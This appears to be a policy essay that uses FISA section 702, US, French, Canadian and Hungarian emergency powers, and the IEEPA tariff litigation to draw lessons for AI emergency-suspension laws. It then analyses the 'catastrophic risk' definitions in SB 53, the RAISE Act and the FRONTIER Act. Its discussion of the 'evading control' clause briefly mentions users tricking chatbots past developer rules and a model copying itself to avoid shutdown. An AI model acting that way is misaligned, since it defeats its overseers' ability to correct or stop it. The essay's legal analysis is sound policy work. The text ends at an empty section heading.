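Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the US government target foreigners outside the United States and collect their emails, calls and messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The surveillance court approves the general procedures and the kinds of intelligence the agencies may seek, usually for a year at a time. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search its share of the material for the American's name without a warrant.

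Some of these searches were plainly improper. The surveillance court described several in an April 2022 opinion, which the government published a year later. One FBI analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search. Other FBI staff searched for people arrested during protests in 2020.

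The number of searches then fell steeply, as the agencies' own summary, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, shows.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures are counts of search terms, not people. The FBI counts each term once, however often its staff use it, and one American may account for several terms. If a single term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI's systems count all 50.

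In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act set new rules for these searches. FBI systems can no longer include section 702 material in a search by default, so staff must opt in. Before searching the material for an American, they need a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The act also bans searches that look only for evidence of a crime, unless someone's life or safety is at risk or the law requires the material for a court case.

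More than half of the fall since 2022 came before the act, so the act can't explain all of it. The FBI had already introduced its own approval procedures, some of which Congress then wrote into law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But the FBI made those changes while section 702 was close to expiring and members of both parties were threatening not to renew it, which gave the FBI's leaders a strong reason to get the numbers down.

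FBI searches rose again in 2025. ODNI says the number "slightly increased", while Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports a 35% rise, citing a letter from the FBI to Congress. The rise was large in percentage terms but small compared with the earlier fall. Because the FBI has to publish the number, readers don't have to rely on an official's description of the change.

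The 2024 act also widened section 702. It added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and extended the duty to assist to almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. These changes show that a renewal bill can expand a power even when most of the debate is about restraining it. They were not mission creep, because Congress made both by open vote.

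The surveillance court had some effect on the new drug purpose. In February 2025 it refused the government's first application because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not clearly require information about Americans to be *necessary* for intelligence purposes, a higher standard than the one for foreigners. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved them in April. The judges had a specific word in the statute to enforce, "necessary", and they published their reasons within months.

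### The renewal of 2026

The sunset clause in section 702 led to a real dispute in 2026, though Congress had renewed the law every time it came up since 2008. The law was due to expire in April, and the White House wanted to extend it unchanged. Many members of Congress wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, a proposal that had failed in the House on a tied vote in 2024.

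Congress first extended the law by ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier criminal penalties for abuse but no general warrant requirement (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate declined to take it up and passed another short extension, which the House accepted by 261 to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). In early June seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a longer renewal (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then failed to pass another short extension, and the law expired on 12 June.

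EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said Republican leaders had caused the impasse by refusing to allow votes on reforms. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) accused Democrats of blocking a tool that their own intelligence leaders considered essential.

Collection continued because existing court orders and the government's directives to companies remain in force until they expire, as *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, a few weeks before the original deadline, so collection can probably continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target. Two Republican committee chairmen had also asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same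 intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

Transitional clauses of this kind are useful because, without one, a valuable intelligence programme could lapse overnight during a dispute over reform, and members of Congress who wanted reform would feel great pressure to give in. But the clause also let the executive branch obtain another year of collection just before Congress was due to decide whether to continue the programme. Nobody outside government could read the March order during the debate, although the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for its release within 15 days.

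In November, after the midterm elections, three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats supported acting before the new members arrived. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026), 27 campaign groups took the opposing position, expecting the next Congress to be more willing to add a warrant requirement. The question was still open at the start of December. Even when Congress takes a sunset clause seriously, it may end up deciding whether to renew the law through a vote on the defence budget.

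### The case for wider use

The security agencies reject the idea that these programmes escaped the law. Judges repeatedly approved the phone records programme, and two of the oversight board's five members disagreed with the recommendation to end it. The wording of section 213 covered drug cases from the start. Congress itself added drug trafficking to section 702, when overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

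The agencies also argue that section 702 is exceptionally useful. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). The oversight board, which had dismissed the phone records programme, agreed in a second report in 2014 that section 702 produced valuable intelligence. In 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms for Americans primarily to protect the person concerned, for example from a foreign cyberattack. Officials say a warrant requirement would block many useful searches because they rarely have enough evidence to show probable cause at the start of an inquiry.

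There is strong evidence that section 702 as a whole is valuable, although the share of briefings that use it does not show how much intelligence the agencies could have obtained by other means. The evidence is weaker for the searches that critics want to restrict. The FBI cut those searches by about 94% between 2022 and 2025, and the agencies still describe the programme as indispensable. It seems likely that most of the earlier searches were not essential and that nobody had discovered this because searching was so easy, although some investigations may have suffered in ways the public can't see.

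The same could happen in an AI testing office. If staff can run any test on any model without having to justify it, they will probably run many that have little to do with catastrophic harm. Requiring them to state in writing which listed risk a test addresses would discourage idle tests without stopping necessary ones.

### Why similar checks had different results

Outside approval worked best when the person giving it had a definite standard to apply. A British magistrate can look up the maximum sentence for an offence, and the surveillance court could check the NSA's procedures against a requirement of necessity. The judges who approved bulk collection had only the word "relevant" to guide them, and they heard only the government's side. Approval under those conditions may make an order look respectable without much scrutiny. An AI act that requires a judge to approve the suspension of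 a model should therefore define the minimum level of harm and let the developer argue against the order.

Publishing counts of how often a power is used also had mixed results. Delayed-notice warrants multiplied despite annual reports, whereas searches under section 702 fell while Congress and the press were watching the figures. The main difference is probably that section 213, which authorizes delayed-notice warrants, is permanent, so nobody has to defend its numbers to keep it, whereas the FBI needed votes to renew section 702. A drafter who wants counts to matter should have them published before each renewal, broken down by listed risk, so that legislators can see whether an office created to deal with biological weapons now spends its time on something else. The sunset clauses in AI bills will be of little use if legislators vote without that information.

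Secret oversight was the least effective kind. The phone records programme continued for seven years while judges and some members of Congress knew about it, then ended within about two and a half years of the leak. The agencies had good reason to hide which numbers they were tracing, but much less reason to hide what they thought "relevant" meant. An AI act can make the same distinction. A regulator may need to conceal the questions in a test, as with the classified AI benchmark of 2026, but it should have to publish any interpretation that extends the law to a new kind of model, harm or developer. Courts should not let it rely on an unpublished interpretation of this kind against anyone.

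Finally, the act should specify what happens to existing orders when a power expires. The government still obtains records under section 215 because its saving clause has no end date, while orders under section 702 can last up to a year. Even a year is a long time to keep a model off the market. The act could let such orders run for 60 days after the power lapses, which would leave time for an ordinary court case if the danger is real.

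## What a drafter can learn from emergency powers

An emergency power is authority that a government may use only while a crisis lasts. A power to suspend an AI model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk would be an emergency power, so it matters whether governments give such powers back. The United States has almost never done so, but Canada gave up its emergency powers after nine days, and many American states took such powers away from their governors after the pandemic.

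### Emergencies that nobody ends

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States was still under four declared emergencies, the oldest from 1933, which kept about 470 special powers available to the president. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act doesn't define an emergency, but it requires the president to declare one publicly and name the statutes the government will use. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. In its original form, the act let Congress cancel an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature.

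This right to cancel, called a legislative veto, was the main check on the president, and Congress lost it because of a deportation case. The House of Representatives had used a similar veto to overrule immigration officials who wanted to let a former student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional because Congress never presented them to the president to sign or reject. Presidents kept their discretion after the ruling, which Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) describes as destroying a bargain in which Congress gave presidents discretion it could take back.

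Congress then amended the act so that only a joint resolution "enacted into law" can end an emergency. The president can veto a joint resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

Lawfare argues that Congress has more power than this suggests, since a president may hesitate to veto a resolution with strong support. In 2023, President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency even though he opposed it. But he had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so he gave up little.

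The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations since 1976, and just over 50 were still in force on 24 June 2026. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. In 2014 President Obama ended the substance of an emergency over Iraq but left the declaration standing, and the White House renewed it again in May 2026. Another emergency, over Iran's oil industry, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a mistimed notice, and the government then renewed it as though it had never lapsed. New declarations have become more frequent. Presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025), and the Brennan Center's list shows eleven in the next seventeen months.

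The total overstates the problem. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, and some of those threats have lasted for decades. But the procedure gives nobody a reason to check which threats still exist. The president can renew a declaration with a short notice, and Congress doesn't have to vote.

Congress now needs to act to stop a declared emergency. Representative Chip Roy's *Article One Act* (2026) would reverse this default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

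### From sanctions to tariffs

Most of the declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad through measures such as blocking transactions and freezing property. Congress meant it to be narrower than its predecessor, a law from the First World War that presidents had stretched to cover peacetime crises at home.

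Presidents have added new subjects to old IEEPA emergencies. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks. In 2023 President Biden relied on that emergency in his executive order on AI, which planned a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In his first term, Trump had declared an emergency over foreign technology in communications networks in 2019, and in August 2020 he used it to try to ban TikTok and WeChat, Chinese-owned apps that millions of Americans used to talk to each other.

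The attempt to restrict TikTok under IEEPA failed because of an exclusion clause. Since 1988 the act has barred the president from regulating "informational materials", directly or indirectly, and federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on this clause when they blocked the restrictions. The clause forced the government to make its case to Congress, which passed a separate law against TikTok in 2024 that the Supreme Court upheld.

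No president used IEEPA to impose tariffs before 2025. That February, President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and put tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over "large and persistent" trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10% on almost every country. He could change the rates at will. Within a week of announcing the April tariffs, he had raised the new rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day he raised it to 125%. In July he declared an emergency over Brazil, partly because its courts were prosecuting its former president Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally. He used that emergency to justify further tariffs. A drafter of AI law should worry most about this kind of political use.

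On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute. The majority replied that "regulate" doesn't ordinarily include taxing, and that the government could not name any other statute in which it did. None of the other eight verbs in IEEPA's list of presidential powers, which runs from "investigate" to "prohibit", involves raising revenue. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

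Chief Justice Roberts would also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. He wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough without the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, thought "regulate" plainly covered tariffs because tariffs are a way to control imports. A future court could therefore read a different emergency law more broadly, so an AI act shouldn't depend on the doctrine to keep it narrow.

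The Court did not decide whether a trade deficit that has lasted for decades can be an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The government argued that courts cannot review such a declaration, and the majority did not need to answer because it could enforce the statute's list of permitted actions. An AI act should therefore list what an official may do to a model as carefully as it lists the dangers that justify doing it.

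The ruling came about a year after the first tariffs. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their decisions during the appeal, so importers kept paying. By August 2026 the government had processed nearly $100 billion in refunds, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?* (2026). A refund would not bring back the users a developer lost while its model was off the market for a year, or make up for what those users were unable to read or ask.

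President Trump also moved quickly to another law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with "balance-of-payments deficits". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) points out that the government had earlier told an appeals court that this section had no obvious application to trade deficits. The time limit mattered because Congress was unlikely to extend the tariffs before the midterm elections. But Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, reported that trade lawyers expected the administration to replace them before they expired on 24 July, using section 301 of the same act, which requires an investigation but has no comparable deadline. The Commerce Department's export-control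 order against AI models in June 2026 suggests that AI law has the same weakness.

### France after the Paris attacks

On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the French government declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law. The law allowed the interior minister to put people under house arrest and local prefects to order home searches, both without a judge's prior approval.

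Two weeks later Paris hosted the United Nations climate summit. The government had banned demonstrations, and the minister confined 24 climate activists to their home towns until the summit ended on 12 December. Nobody suspected them of terrorism. Several appealed, and on 11 December the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, refused to lift the house arrest orders. It reasoned that the law required only serious reasons to think that someone's behaviour threatened "security and public order", even if that person had no connection with the danger that had caused the emergency. It also reasoned that the police were too busy with terrorism to handle disorder at the summit as well. The Constitutional Council upheld the house arrest provision later that month.

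The activists got a hearing within days, much sooner than the American importers or the Canadian protesters did, but the hearing did not help them because the standard was so loose. Fast review could work when the facts were in dispute. In January 2016 the Council of State suspended the house arrest of a man police had accused of photographing the home of a *Charlie Hebdo* journalist, after he showed that he was visiting his mother nearby.

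Parliament extended the emergency six times, though the extension of May 2016 left out the power to search homes without a judge's approval. On 14 July President Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month, but that evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament renewed the emergency within a week and restored the searches. It is hard to call that renewal a pretext, but officials kept using the powers for purposes other than preventing terrorism. Amnesty International counted 639 orders issued between November 2015 and May 2017 to keep particular people away from protests, 574 of them related to demonstrations against a new labour law.

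The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, when a new security act let the government keep narrower versions of several of its emergency powers. Prefects could still close places of worship, and the minister could still restrict a person's movements. Most of the powers could now be used only to prevent terrorism, so the minister could no longer use them against climate activists, and searches of homes needed a judge's approval. Parliament set the most intrusive powers to expire in 2020, extended them into 2021 and then made them permanent.

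Parliament voted openly on this extension, so it is legitimate by the test set out earlier. But by the 2017 vote the government had been using the powers for two years, and legislators who voted against them would have had to explain why they were taking a tool away from the police. The votes of 2017 and 2021 would probably have been harder to win in October 2015. A drafter should require published counts before each renewal, and these would help here too, especially if they showed whom officials had used the power against.

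### Canada's written threshold

The closest precedent for a capability threshold is Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, because it sets out in some detail the conditions that must be met before the government may act. Parliament wrote it to replace the War Measures Act, which the government had used in 1970 to arrest hundreds of people in Quebec without charge.

The federal cabinet can declare a "public order emergency" only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to the security of Canada, that the situation is too serious for the provinces to handle, and that no other Canadian law is adequate to deal with it. The act takes its definition of such a threat from the statute that governs CSIS, the country's intelligence service. The definition covers espionage, foreign interference, plots to overthrow the government and "acts of serious violence against persons or property"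 for political, religious or ideological ends. It excludes lawful protest and dissent unless they accompany one of the listed threats. Parliament must vote on the declaration, which expires after 30 days unless the government extends it, and a public inquiry must follow.

Canada first used its Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022. Truckers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules had blocked streets in Ottawa for more than two weeks, and other protesters had blocked border crossings. The cabinet banned certain assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked it on 23 February, after police had cleared the streets.

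CSIS had advised that the protests did not meet the definition in its own statute. The government decided that the cabinet could interpret the same words more broadly, and it refused to publish the legal advice behind that decision. Judge Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, reluctantly concluded in February 2023 that the cabinet had met the threshold, and said that reasonable people could disagree.

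Justice Richard Mosley of Canada's Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government's 2022 invocation of the Emergencies Act was unreasonable. The economic disruption was serious, but it did not amount to the serious violence that the act requires, and the police had already dealt with a weapons cache at one border blockade using ordinary criminal law. On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously upheld his decision, confirming that the government had exceeded its legal authority and violated the right to free expression. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that the account-freezing scheme also breached the protection against unreasonable search and seizure.

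These rulings are notable because courts in the common law tradition have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies, as Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) observes. The judges could apply a definition with a settled meaning in another statute, which was a clearer test than "unusual and extraordinary". But the courts took almost two years to reach a first decision and nearly four to finish the appeal, while the emergency itself had lasted nine days. The threshold did not restrain the cabinet at the time, though it may restrain the next cabinet, which will know that a court can enforce the act's wording.

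A drafter could improve on the Canadian design by requiring the government to publish the expert agency's finding when the agency reports that a threat falls short of the act's definition, and to explain why it disagrees. For an AI model, the finding would be the result of a capability test, which leaves less room for a "wider view" than an assessment of a protest does.

### Do emergency powers always persist?

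One country's experience can't settle this, so comparative research is useful, although it is less direct than one would like. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that other institutions often constrained the executive. Courts reviewed measures, legislatures passed new laws for the crisis, and regional governments resisted central ones. These findings contradict the conventional theory that other institutions step aside in a crisis because only the executive can act fast enough.

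The study covers only the start of the pandemic, so it shows that checks can work during an emergency but not whether the powers ended afterwards. Ginsburg and Versteeg also suggest that the older theory came from national security crises and may not fit pandemics. An AI emergency could resemble either. The public could see hospitals filling in 2020, but an official who suspends a model over a weapons risk may say that the evidence is secret, which would leave judges and legislators much less able to check the decision.

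American states provide better evidence on persistence. All fifty governors used emergency powers during the pandemic, and many legislatures then cut them back. Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that this was a shortsighted overcorrection that will leave governors unable to respond to the next disaster. If he is right, the backlash took away powers that states will need, just as the backlash against CISA's work on speech damaged its work on election security.

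About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored these by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. In a cross-country study published in 2022, they compared the scores with what happened after natural disasters. After controlling for the severity of the disaster, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. The first result surprised them, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

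That explanation is a guess. Countries with generous emergency provisions may differ in other ways that affect earthquake deaths, such as the honesty of their building inspectors. Controlling for severity doesn't remove those differences. The study does weaken the common argument that strict conditions on emergency power lead to more deaths, since it found no sign that looser conditions save lives.

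Hungary is the strongest case for the pessimists. In March 2020 its parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats, let the government rule by decree for as long as the pandemic emergency lasted, with no end date. The same act made spreading false information that hampered the response a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. One decree that spring moved the local business tax from a Samsung factory from the opposition-run town of Göd to the county, which Orbán's party controlled. The government gave up its decree powers in June but soon had new ones. In May 2022, just as the pandemic emergency was ending, parliament amended the constitution to allow emergency rule because of war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared a new emergency over Ukraine the same day. Parliament was still extending it in 2025.

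Hungary's legislature could have refused emergency powers and its constitutional court could have objected, but Orbán's party controlled the legislature and had chosen most of the court's judges. Written limits do little when the same people control every body that could enforce them. Emergency powers therefore often persist where the executive can renew them itself or controls those who vote on renewal, and much less often elsewhere.

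### Which limits have evidence behind them

There is good evidence that a written threshold can restrain a government if its terms are specific and a court will apply them. In Canada, the government lost in two courts because it had not met the statutory definition. No president has been stopped by IEEPA's vague definition, but courts relied on the statute's list of permitted actions to block the tariffs and on its exclusion clause to block the first TikTok ban. This suggests that an AI act should precisely define the danger, the measures an official may take, and the subjects that are off limits.

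How well automatic expiry works depends on who can renew the powers. A one-year limit that the US president can extend alone has left dozens of emergencies in force. Expiry works better when renewal needs a vote, as the 150-day limit on tariffs shows, but French legislators renewed their emergency six times, and Hungarian legislators have seldom refused their government's requests. An AI act should end a suspension after a fixed period unless somebody outside the executive agrees to continue it, and should bar officials from redeclaring the same emergency on the same facts.

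The evidence for fast court review comes mostly from cases that lacked it. The tariffs lasted a year, and the Canadian courts ruled long after the accounts were open again. French courts ruled quickly but applied a standard that almost any order could meet, so the climate activists lost the day before their confinement was due to end. To be useful, review needs both speed and a strict standard.

A duty to give reasons has the weakest support on its own. American presidents give reasons each time they declare or renew an emergency, but they often repeat the previous year's wording. Reasons mattered in Canada because a judge could compare them with a legal definition. But the cabinet kept secret the legal advice behind its wider reading of "threat". American officials had similarly hidden their reading of "relevant" in the phone records programme.

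## Writing the definition of catastrophic harm

Canada's courts could enforce the threshold in the Emergencies Act because its key term already had a settled meaning in another statute. The definition of "catastrophic risk" that American AI laws share, by contrast, is little more than a year old. California enacted it in SB 53 in September 2025, New York adopted it in March 2026, and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act used a modified version in July.

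AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's wording. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

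- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that is already public, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

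New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed that ban when they adopted California's definition, and that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the definition therefore mainly determines what developers must assess, publish and report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could use the definition to suspend a model, so loose wording would do more damage there.

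### The risk and the model's part in it

"Foreseeable" excludes accidents nobody could have predicted, and "material" excludes negligible risks, but none of these laws specifies a probability. Suppose testers estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone will use a model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. A developer could call that risk immaterial, and an official could answer that it amounts to ten expected deaths a year. By that reasoning, even a very unlikely scenario could justify almost any order if the imagined disaster were bad enough. A drafter can limit this by requiring evidence from tests of the model itself.

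The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, limits its emergency power to an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording requires the risk to be close at hand, even if the harm is years away. A model that might help someone build a weapon in 2031 presents a risk today, so on this reading "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might give the word its ordinary meaning, but the drafter could settle the question by requiring that the harm be likely to happen, or to become impossible to prevent, before a court could hear an ordinary case. The second possibility covers a developer that is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

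"Materially contribute" excludes incidental help. If a man planning a nerve gas attack uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter to his landlord, the chatbot has not materially contributed to the attack. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) interprets "materially" as requiring a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome.

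Mowshowitz's reading is sensible, but SB 53 does not define the word, and "contribute" is weaker than "enable". An official could argue that a model contributed materially to a plot by translating messages and drawing up a budget, even if the plotters could easily have done both themselves. A drafter could write Mowshowitz's reading into the act by counting only incidents that would probably not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without the model's help.

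### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The casualty and damage thresholds have changed from bill to bill. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, required "mass casualties", which it did not quantify, or, for some kinds of incident, $500 million in damage. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original threshold was 100 people killed or seriously injured. The current threshold is lower, and 51 serious injuries meet it even if nobody dies.

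"Serious injury" is also ambiguous. SB 53 refers elsewhere to "bodily injury" and the FRONTIER Act to "serious physical injury". Courts often assume that legislators who use different words mean different things, so an official could argue that "serious injury" includes psychological harm. It would be much easier to find 51 people distressed by a chatbot than 51 people physically injured with its help. The drafter should write "serious bodily injury", which federal criminal law already defines.

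The property floor covers tangible and intangible property but excludes any loss in the value of equity. Without that exclusion, a model good enough to replace a popular kind of office software could count as a catastrophe because it had cut the value of software companies' shares by billions of dollars. But the exclusion doesn't mention bonds, currencies, house prices or a company's reputation, and lawyers sometimes treat reputation as intangible property. A drafter who wants to protect data and money could name those two and exclude lost sales, reputation and market prices.

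Inflation will also widen the definition. SB 1047 adjusted its dollar amounts every year, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do not adjust the $1 billion floor. At 3% inflation the floor would lose half its real value in about 24 years, and the laws would apply to much smaller incidents without a legislative vote.

The words "single incident" stop officials from adding up unrelated harms until they reach the floor. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft of a federal law left these words out, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, but the July bill includes them. None of the laws defines an incident. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York juries had to decide whether two planes hitting the World Trade Center were one insured event or two, and they reached different answers for different insurers. It would be similarly hard to decide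 whether a self-copying program that damaged 40,000 companies over three months caused one incident or many. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering a "series of cyberattacks". A drafter could count attacks as one incident if they have the same technical cause or the same person directs them.

### The closed list

SB 53 counts help with weapons only if it is "expert-level". The FRONTIER Act instead counts "assistance that is not publicly available". Most advice on one person's particular problem meets that test, because nobody has published an answer to that exact question. A chatbot that tells a pest controller why a fumigant isn't spreading through a grain store has given advice of this kind, and a poisoner might find it useful. A definition that required help to be both expert-level and not publicly available would be safer.

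The FRONTIER Act also adds cyber weapons to the list, which fills a gap. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a skilled criminal who supervises the model closely. But the FRONTIER Act does not define "cyber weapon", so the term could cover programs that companies use to test their own networks by finding and exploiting security flaws. The definition should require that somebody designed or adapted the program to damage or take over computers without their owners' permission.

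Murder, assault, extortion and theft are well-chosen crimes for a law that should stay away from speech. The list does not include incitement, defamation or any election offence. Theft by false pretense comes closest to a speech offence, since it involves lying, but the liar must also obtain somebody's property. SB 1047 was much broader, covering any crime in California's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including incitement to riot, provided that the model acted with "limited" human oversight and caused enough harm.

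The narrower list is still unclear in places. Theft requires an intention to steal, and none of the texts explains how to decide what a model intended. The FRONTIER Act does not specify which state's definition of assault applies. It is also hard to judge whether oversight is "meaningful" when a person approves 300 of a model's actions an hour without reading them.

The clause about evading control is the loosest. Users regularly trick chatbots into breaking their developers' rules, and an official could call that evading control, though the phrase is usually taken to mean a model copying itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. A developer that has published a model's weights may also have no control left for the model to evade. The drafter should define evasion as the model's own action to prevent its developer or user from monitoring, correcting or stopping it.

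SB 1047 also had a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to those it listed, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In the comments on Mowshowitz's guide, a critic imagined the governor seeing a fake image online, calling it a threat to democracy and telling the attorney general to shut down the model that made it. A defender of the bill was confident that courts would follow the text and offered to bet on it. The critic replied that the text included those "other grave harms", and expected most of the pressure to come through official guidance anyway.

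Both had a point. A judge could have rejected the claim because a fake image is not comparable to a chemical attack, but a developer deciding what its chatbot may say also has to consider what an official might argue. Leaving out the catch-all was probably the most important improvement in SB 53. However, a closed list can miss something. If a model helped a terrorist build and direct a swarm of armed drones that killed 200 people, SB 53 would probably not apply, since the drones are not on its list of weapons and a human was in charge. A legislature that thinks this likely should add such weapons by name.

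### What the exclusions protect

Legislators added the exclusions for public information, loss of equity value and lawful federal activity while narrowing SB 53's other definitions, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The public information exclusion covers information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Under this exclusion, a chatbot repeating a chemistry textbook does not count. Because the other source can't be a foundation model, a developer can't excuse its own model by showing that a rival's provides the same information.

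It is unclear how narrowly or broadly the exclusion for public information applies. If a model combines fragments from forty scientific papers into clear instructions, each fragment is public but the instructions are not, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. That is the right result for instructions for making a virus, but an official could use the same reasoning against a useful summary of published safety research. A developer could also stretch the exclusion by citing a single post on an obscure forum as proof that information was public. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. As AI writes more of the web, it will also become harder to find a source other than a foundation model.

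This exclusion does not protect speech in general. A new political essay by a chatbot is not available anywhere else, so it falls outside the definition only because the list of mechanisms does not include it. Courts relied on an express exclusion for "informational materials" to block the first TikTok ban, and an AI act should have one too. It could exclude harm that happens only because people were persuaded by lawful expression, while still covering fraud and instructions for weapons.

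The exclusion for lawful federal activity keeps military and intelligence work out of these laws. It does not cover state governments, and it is unclear how far it protects a private company working for a federal agency. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An administration could therefore shield a favoured developer from these laws by giving it a federal contract. The drafter could limit the exclusion to the model's use for the government, so that the model remains covered when the developer sells it to the public.

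The exclusion for models combined with other software mostly repeats the requirement of material contribution. It is useful when a company builds a frontier model into a larger product and another part of the product fails.

Two other provisions weaken the definition. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours coverage in doubtful cases. This may be harmless in a disclosure law, but an act with a blocking power should require a narrow reading. New York copied the definition, but its bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also lets the regulator consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", without defining safety.

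### Europe's wider definition

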